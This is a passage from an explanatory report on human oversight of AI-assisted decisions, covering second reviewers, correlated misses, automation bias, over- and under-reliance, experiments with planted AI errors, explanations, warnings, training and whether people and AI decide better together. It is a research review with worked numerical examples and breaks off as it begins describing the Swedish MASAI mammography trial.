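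In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose signal detection theory as a general way to study how people oversee AI, including how they detect unfair outputs. Detecting unfairness also requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first. Overriding a loan decision may correct an error under one standard and create one under another.

### Adding a second reviewer

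If two operators each miss 40% of errors independently, both miss 16%, or 8 of the 50. Whether the second operator reduces the total number of errors depends on what the company does when the two disagree. If either can cancel a recommendation, they also wrongly cancel about 74 sound ones, nearly twice as many as one operator would, leaving 82 errors in total. If both must object, they correct only 18 errors but wrongly cancel one or two sound recommendations, leaving about 34 errors. Requiring both to object is better unless a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a needless override, in which case it is better to let either operator cancel.

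Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a quarter of all errors look right to everyone, and each operator independently misses 20% of the rest. Each operator still misses 40% overall, but both miss 25% + 75% × 0.2² = 28%, or 14 errors instead of 8. A third operator would reduce that share only to 25.6%, compared with 6.4% if all three were fully independent, and no number of operators could reduce it below 25%.

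*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives the general formula for two checkers who work separately. The chance that both miss an error is the product of their individual miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how far the same cases are difficult for both. In the control room, this is 16% plus 12%. In the paper's own example, breast-screening software, the covariance can be negative if the software does well on the cancers that people find hardest. Such software could be valuable even if it performed much worse than people on other cases.

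The nuclear industry has used rough figures for dependence between human errors since the 1980s. For "high dependence", a widely used handbook assumes that if the first person fails, the second person's chance of failing is halfway between their usual rate and 100%. If each person usually fails 40% of the time, the second person's chance rises to 70% and both fail 28% of the time, as in the control-room example. This match is not evidence for the handbook's figure. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook gave no documented basis for its levels of dependence and recommended revising them. Their preliminary estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, ranged from about 20% to 100% dependence for different pairs of actions. Each estimate was based on at most 16 trials and one or two joint failures.

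### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Some cases are hard for everybody, and reviewers may share the same faulty information. If a broken sensor reports that a line is cool, the tool, the first operator and the second operator may all approve the same dangerous plan. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), a paper on assessing human error in nuclear plants, emphasises mistaken understanding that persists from one action to the next. An operator who presses the wrong button but understands the situation is no more likely to make another error, whereas one who has misdiagnosed the fault probably is. A new crew does not guarantee independence, since an organisation's culture can give both crews the same assumptions. New information can break the dependence between errors, unless people explain it away.

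A second reviewer who knows the first one's verdict may adopt it. In hospitals, for example, two nurses may check the same medicine. Human Reliability's *checking is important for everyday life* (2024) distinguishes independent double checks from "primed" ones, in which the first person shares information that could bias the second. It cites a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double checking led to fewer medication errors than single checking. This finding does not settle whether well-designed independent checks work.

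Several AI checkers can also share a blind spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and all of them together found 93, so the systems often missed different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Pooling the systems' results caught more errors, but he did not measure false alarms, which would also accumulate. If a paper's authors accepted every objection, the combined systems might therefore reduce or increase the number of errors in it.

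In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison that included both kinds of mistake. They studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. Overruling the AI on a yes-or-no decision therefore takes two people. Using recorded human judgements from ten datasets, including ones on skin cancer and deepfakes, they calculated that in every dataset this procedure would beat giving one person the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It would require a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

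The second person was less helpful when the AI was wrong. Even when the first person had found the right answer, the second rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. People who received the AI's advice after making their own judgement rejected such wrong advice 80% of the time. This suggests that people and the AI found many of the same cases difficult. The procedure was still the most accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases and the second person often confirmed its correct answers. If missing an AI error does much more harm than rejecting a correct output, the most accurate procedure overall could still be the wrong choice.

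### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts every caught error as corrected. This is right for yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one, but an operator who rejects a bad switching plan must still find a better one. The formula also ignores the time a review takes. Both omissions make the check look better than it is. Including review time adds a term, t, for the loss from reviewing one output, measured in needless overrides. The check is then worthwhile only if edk > (1 − e)f + t. With an error rate of 5%, the original operator and k = 10, t must stay below about 0.26. Delay helps only if useful information arrives in the meantime, such as a new reading from the line.

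*Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates the effect of review time in a test where an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts. A complete check took 27 minutes and found every planted error, while an error that escaped wasted 10 hours. Even with a perfect check, reviewing therefore saved time only if the error rate exceeded 4.5% (27 minutes out of 600). The reviewer was given these figures, and it usually checked everything or nothing, switching near that rate.

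The case for a human check is usually stronger when people also learn from the corrections. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting individual outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which people look for patterns over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. If most of the operator's 30 corrections in a week have the same cause, such as an outdated limit for one line, fixing it prevents errors in every later week. But the operator also made 38 needless overrides, so if the company treats every override as proof that the tool was wrong, more than half of its new training examples will be mislabelled.

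A human check can also be worthwhile because it deters errors, even if it catches none. A provider may test a tool more thoroughly if it expects the operator to report errors, and people who submit information may be more honest if somebody might read it. But the provider could also test less if it expects the operator to catch the remaining errors. The effect depends largely on who bears the consequences of the errors the operator misses.

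A check can also make people more willing to accept an AI system. In an online experiment with 292 participants, Sele and Chugunova (2024, *Putting a human in the loop*) let people choose between predictions from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. The preference for the algorithm rose by 7 percentage points when participants could adjust its recommendations. However, their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were at their worst.

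A human check can reduce errors by making people willing to use a tool that is better than their alternative. If operators refused to use an unchecked switching tool and made 100 errors a week by hand, a check that persuaded them to use it and left 58 errors would prevent 42 errors a week, even though the tool alone would have made only 50. Greater acceptance can do harm if the tool is worse than the method it replaces. Chiodo and colleagues cite the argument that human oversight can legitimise flawed government algorithms without fixing their basic faults, and so help keep them in use.

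## How people over-rely and under-rely on AI advice

A catch rate of 60% means that the operator approved 20 of the 50 wrong switching plans, but it doesn't show why. The operator's screens may not have shown the fault, in which case the operator was misinformed. Or a screen may have shown it, and the operator didn't look, or looked and trusted the tool anyway. Either would be automation bias, a risk that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions by name.

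### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it. For example, a grid operator might approve a plan that sends more power through a line whose gauge already reads near the limit. People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, the operator might miss an overload that the wall display shows but the tool didn't forecast.

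In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available, meaning that a person with the right expertise could have recognised the conflict with proper effort. If a broken sensor feeds the same false reading to the tool and the operator, approving the plan is a mistake but not automation bias. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, so an operator with ten seconds per plan may be overloaded rather than biased.

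Complacency, a fault closely related to automation bias, is a failure of monitoring in which people detect fewer malfunctions when automation does a job than when they do it by hand. It often leads to automation bias, but an operator can be biased without being complacent, for example by checking every display and then following the tool even though the displays contradict it.

Following an accurate tool is not a bias merely because the tool is sometimes wrong. Suppose the operator judges each plan independently of the tool and is right 80% of the time. In a week, they will doubt 40 of the 50 wrong plans and 190 of the 950 sound ones. The tool is right in 190 of these 230 disagreements, or 83%. If all errors matter equally and the operator knows nothing more about each case, they should follow the tool every time, even though 40 of the plans they doubted will be wrong. If they also had a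 live reading that was right 99% of the time, it would conflict with about 59 plans and be right about 50 of them, so ignoring it would be automation bias.

Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, giving AI advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. One form is algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a tool after seeing it fail, even if it is more accurate than they are. Overconfidence can also cause under-reliance. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment responded too little to AI predictions. One of the researchers said in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that this was more because people overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. Telling people how accurate the AI is would not correct that overconfidence. *Combining Human Expertise with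 Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists also underweight AI predictions.

The fact-checkers also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. A person can therefore give advice too little weight on average and still be poorly prepared to notice when it is wrong.

Agreement with an AI is not enough to distinguish these cases. Researchers also need to know what the person thought before seeing the advice:

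| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Follows the AI | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own judgement | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Right | Follows the AI | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own judgement | Under-reliance |

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, applied measures of this type to more than 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners. Practitioners and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely. With MRI scans, practitioners tended to stick to their first answer, so they benefited less from the AI than they could have.

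The table classifies single decisions in hindsight, but a bias is a pattern across many decisions. The table would count the operator who is right 80% of the time as over-relying 40 times a week, even though that operator is following the best available rule. People may also follow a tool they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk scores were reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk.

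### Experiments with planted errors

The early experiments were in aviation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% complied, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same error.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid on a simulated flight task. In the study, 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions at six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and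 map were always right.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, reports that students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.2 of them. The aided students also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) wrote that the disparity "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid made fewer errors overall:

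| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 where the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid prevented about 11 errors per student and caused about 6. It would do more harm than good only if the errors it caused were at least 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented. This is possible in a real cockpit, where an aid may be most likely to fail in an unusual emergency.

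Planted errors mislead expert radiologists as well as these students. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI's. The first ten ratings were correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the group sizes.

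| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The correct and wrong suggestions were for different mammograms, so some of the gap could arise because the images with wrong suggestions were harder. The comparison also doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated those images without a suggestion. But it does show both over-reliance and under-reliance. The inexperienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions and rejected a fifth of the correct ones, so they lacked the ability to tell the two apart. If these rates hold for the last 40 images, they rated about 62% of them correctly, whereas copying every suggestion would have given 70%.

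In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, so harder images can't explain the difference in their ratings. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. But experience doesn't always protect people. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

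These experiments don't show whether people defer to AI in particular or to any advice. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10 from either "a colleague" or "an AI", and then gave their own mark. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw work with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient.

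When teachers thought a colleague had given a mark that was too harsh, they ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 points when they thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI made no significant difference.

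Teachers who thought a colleague had made a three-point mistake still left almost half of it uncorrected on average, although the checklist practically gave them the answer, so much of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI. The AI label made this somewhat worse, but only when the mark was too strict. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence in an AI. This explanation is tentative, because they asked for the teachers' opinions only after the marking, and teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether it was too strict or too lenient.

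### When call screeners overruled a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test outside the laboratory. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers saw wrong scores.

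In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers did use the tool, since they investigated 71% of the highest-risk reports after it was introduced, up from 58% before. But they overrode 43% of the mandatory labels that the fault had produced, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels.

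Workers' corrections were clearer when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices, as the agency offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

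The workers had heard the call, which the score did not include. They could also look up the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct even though the fault had corrupted the tool's summary of them. The workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw data. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions contributed to the result, but they couldn't vary the conditions to test this.

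This differs from the mammogram experiment in the type of error as well as the result. Somebody who opens the file can easily notice a missing prison record or an earlier report of neglect. If the tool had used correct records but weighted them wrongly, the file would not have contradicted the score so plainly. The 43% is also not strictly a catch rate, because workers consider other factors besides risk and could have had good reasons to investigate a family with an inflated score or to close a report with a correct one.

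### Advice that fits what people already believe

An average override rate can hide large differences between cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study algorithms in public administration, use the term selective adherence to describe people following advice more readily when it matches what they already believe, such as a stereotype.

Suppose an official accepts 90% of high fraud scores for immigrants and 60% for everyone else. If both groups have the same number of high scores, the official accepts 75% overall, which might look like healthy scepticism. If the official is no more likely to override a wrong score than a right one, they correct 10% of the wrong high scores for immigrants and 40% for everyone else. The decisions then discriminate even if the AI is equally accurate for both groups.

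De-Arteaga and colleagues cite two studies of courts that fit this pattern. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, where human errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to accept mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences but to discount mistakenly harsh ones. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such difference by race or neighbourhood poverty that would have made existing disparities worse.

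Prior beliefs sometimes help people judge AI advice. An operator who knows that a certain switch often jams has reason to distrust plans that depend on it. Such a belief improves the operator's check if it helps predict where the tool is wrong. The company can test this by comparing the operator's overrides with what later happened to the line.

### Explanations

Showing people the AI's reasons might help them find its mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step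 reasoning.

| Format | Accuracy of the AI's first answer | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the AI's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses give little support for this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and in 25% to 31% when it came with little or no explanation. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from radiologists accepting more of the correct answers, or from the AI itself, which gave slightly more correct answers in that format. When the researchers kept only the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format,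 the benefit was no longer significant, though this removed the cases in which the format mattered most. Another analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

The ranked list had a clearer drawback, because radiologists gave its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. The list may have made the first answer look as if somebody had already considered the others, even though listing alternatives is supposed to stop doctors from settling on an answer too early.

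An explanation can even raise people's trust in an unreliable system. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which people learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, people trusted it more.

### Warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings using an invented disease. Participants decided whether tissue samples were diseased based on whether they contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was always wrong about samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right about all the others. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they repeated its mistake.

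In the first experiment, 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second half of the assisted task, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors on the critical samples than the group given no information. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error is better than emphasising accuracy. But the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports giving an error rate more strongly than any particular wording. The groups also did not differ significantly once the AI was removed.

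In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases reduced how much people copied the biased AI's mistake. But in the third, people who had the AI's help and the warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

Knowing roughly how often the AI failed was also not enough to stop people from following its mistakes. The uninformed students in the first experiment followed them the most, although they estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate. They did not use this knowledge to spot the failures, even though the AI failed on the same type of sample every time. The main measure covered only samples on which the AI was wrong, so it cannot show whether warned people also rejected more of its correct suggestions.

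### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer exposes disagreements they may never notice if they see it first. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes good reliance as clinicians forming their own hypotheses first and then checking any disagreement with the AI, though it presents this as a proposal rather than a finding.

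People often give up a correct first judgement. In a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times.

People may also follow wrong AI advice about what to do after judging a case correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents rated breast images and recommended next steps while an AI supplied wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly, they still changed their recommendation to match the AI. Asking doctors to record a rating first would therefore not be enough to prevent this if they see the AI's estimate before choosing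 between a biopsy and a follow-up scan.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's answer can also cause under-reliance, as with the practitioners who stuck to their first reading of an MRI scan. These studies do not show whether judging first reduces errors overall. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to judge first or to see the AI's answer immediately, then counting both the wrong suggestions they accepted and the correct ones they rejected.

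### Training

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used the flight task again to test whether training helps. They assigned 144 students to work alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, some learned that they had to, and others also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. Training about the bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, probably because trained people can check a wrong instruction but nothing prompts them to check when an instruction is missing. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone.

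General knowledge of AI seems to offer less protection. Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy, though the training may have reduced the effect. In the Greek experiment, the AI label clearly affected teachers who considered themselves good with technology and had no detectable effect on the others, but the evidence for a difference between these groups is weak.

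Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers in that experiment, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, and that telling them AI can be wrong is not enough. Her team is developing a programme for teachers based on this idea, but has not yet shown that it works. For the control room, such training might involve practising on past plans with planted faults, including overloads that the tool did not flag.

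### Misplaced trust or a failure to judge

Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias, and therefore about what is wrong with it. Some think people use the AI's answer as a shortcut to avoid the effort of looking for evidence. Others think people look at the evidence but trust the system more than it deserves. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that both happen. They call it weak automation bias when people don't check the evidence, and strong automation bias when they know of contrary evidence and follow the system anyway.

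Several experiments support the shortcut account. The students in Skitka's flight simulator thought the aid was about 81% reliable when it was 94% reliable, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. The uninformed students in Vicente and Matute's first experiment also slightly overestimated how often the AI failed. Overestimating the system's average accuracy therefore can't explain why either group followed bad advice.

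Other evidence points to trust in AI advice. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people predicted from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

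Jovchevski and colleagues consider weak automation bias a form of negligence, because people in high-stakes roles owe others a certain level of care. In strong automation bias, a person looks at the evidence but still defers to the system, giving it unwarranted authority. They argue that this undermines the person's autonomy and breaches a duty to exercise human judgement.

Deferring may be rational for an expert who is unsure of their own assessment and has had good experience with the system. But Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is justified depends on what the system can do, not on how confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contained too few people with such incomes, which is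 a specific reason to distrust it in this case, but accepts the label because the system is usually right.

The reply works for the loan officer but less well for the pathologists. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 changes that made an estimate worse as strong automation bias, and the 29 that improved one as beneficial. The pathologists may have had the same reasons for both kinds of change, and they could not know in advance which would help. Unless they had a specific reason to doubt the AI in the 38 cases, as the loan officer did, the fair test is whether changing their estimates helped overall. By a simple count it did not, though the margin is small.

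Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be right when a system is reliably and significantly better than people at something people cannot check. In other cases, they would add "epistemic friction", meaning tools that interrupt users and prompt them to reflect on the AI's advice. The usefulness of this friction depends on what users can check the advice against. If it made the control-room operator consult a live reading, the operator could stop many of the 50 wrong plans. If it only made the operator act on their own opinion, and that opinion was right 80% of the time, they would stop 40 wrong plans a week but also cancel 190 sound ones.

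## Whether people and AI decide better together

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In the earlier control-room example, operators made 100 errors a week by hand, the tool made 50 alone, and operators who checked the tool left 58. Complementarity there would require fewer than 50 errors a week.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call complementarity "human-AI synergy" and use "human augmentation" for the weaker result, in which the pair beats the unaided person. Augmentation is a sensible standard where law or ethics rules out letting the AI decide alone, because the alternative is then an unaided person. Where the AI could decide alone and the person is there to improve accuracy, the pair has to achieve synergy.

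Many studies test only for augmentation, meaning that people decide better with AI than without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors hold 260 simulated consultations with difficult cases. Doctors could name up to three diagnoses. These included the right one 74.6% of the time when an AI assistant listened in and made suggestions, and 62.3% of the time when doctors had neither the assistant nor any reference material. Doctors without reference material are a weak comparison, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The study also doesn't show whether the assistant's own list would have beaten 74.6%.

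### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' typical spread. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

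| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among set options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (such as writing or making images) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

Only 34 of the effect sizes came from creation tasks, so the gain on those tasks is uncertain, although it differs significantly from the loss on decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine detail. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

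One set of experiments, which used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks, shows why it matters who is better alone:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who chose at random when to follow the AI would end up somewhere between its accuracy and their own. The hotel result fits that pattern, but the 90% accuracy on birds is above both, so the people identifying birds must have had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice. The hotel result also left room for improvement, since at least one of the person and the AI would have been right about 88% of the time if their errors had been independent.

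The overall loss is probably a little overstated. The baseline is the better of two measured scores, which tends to be too high when people and AI are closely matched, because the higher score may be partly due to chance. This can't explain the large losses where the AI was well ahead. The results also varied widely between experiments, and they provide little evidence about tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, because the analysis left those out.

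Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most studies had no test of the AI alone.

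The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the newer one. The studies differ in many other ways, so these associations may have other causes. AI agents searched for and read the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the coding may be wrong.

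### Accurate advice that did not help

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, which found that radiologists underweight AI predictions, shows in more detail how a person and an AI can fail to decide better together. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's predicted probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was trained only on X-rays, so only the radiologists could use the history.

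Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists set the standard for a right answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.85, and a formula combining its predictions with the radiologists' own assessments would have reached 0.88, better than either alone. The radiologists' assessments therefore contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

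Clinical history brought the radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the specialists' standard, but the AI's predictions did not significantly improve them on average. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since seeing them shrank the gap between their assessments and the AI's by 18%. They also took slightly longer per case when they saw the predictions.

Radiologists' gains and losses from AI assistance cancelled out on average. They improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. They also improved when they had been unsure, and got worse when they had been confident that nothing was there. More information should never make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence wrongly.

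Agarwal and colleagues infer two errors. The first is underweighting. In their best-fitting model, a radiologist's final odds of disease are

final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (own odds)^d

An ideal reasoner who measured the AI's evidence correctly would give full weight to both that evidence (b = 1) and their own assessment (d = 1). Radiologists gave an estimated 0.26 of full weight to the AI's evidence and 0.88 to their own assessment.

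If radiologists only underweighted the AI's evidence, they would lose some of its value but do no harm. A radiologist who adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough, changes a decision only when the change is correct. The harm comes from the second error, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own when both come from the same X-ray.

### Counting one X-ray twice

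Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, which makes the odds 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. That multiplies the odds by nine, making them 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. The AI then also reports 50%.

If the AI had used separate evidence, such as a blood test, its report would multiply the odds by nine again, to 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. But if the AI has only detected the same shadow, the probability is still 50%, and a radiologist who answers 90% has counted the shadow twice.

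Double counting can even push somebody in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist puts the chance of disease at 50% and the AI reports 25%. Taken alone, the AI's figure is evidence for the disease, because the rate among patients in general is 10%. It triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence therefore triples their own odds, moving from 50% to 75%.

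But the AI's report already takes the same shadow into account, and gives it less weight than the radiologist does. Suppose that, among patients with such a shadow, the AI reports a probability of about 25% for 30% of those who have the disease and 60% of those who don't. Its report should then halve the odds, lowering the radiologist's estimate from 50% to 33%. Underweighting the report makes the mistake smaller but doesn't remove it. With b at 0.26, the factor of three shrinks to about 1.33, so the radiologist goes up to 57% when they should have gone down.

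The radiologists' answers show this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities with it than without it, but an ideal reasoner would have reported lower ones. The researchers calculated that ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist's assessment in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases, and in those cases the AI's prediction did make the assessments worse.

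Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, found both errors in a different setting. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection, followed by a test result. Some physicians learned that the result came from an AI, and others that it came from a dipstick, a common urine test, with the same stated accuracy. Physicians changed their minds 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick. When they saw a redundant result alongside the AI's, they neglected the overlap between the two.

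The X-ray experiment has limits. Its AI dates from 2019, and the radiologists learned about it from instructions and 50 example cases rather than months of use. The two errors are an interpretation, since the researchers inferred them from the best-fitting of several models and had not registered that test in advance. The lack of an average gain doesn't depend on those models. It held under several other definitions of a right answer, and paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

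### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial, a much larger study, had a better result. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support.

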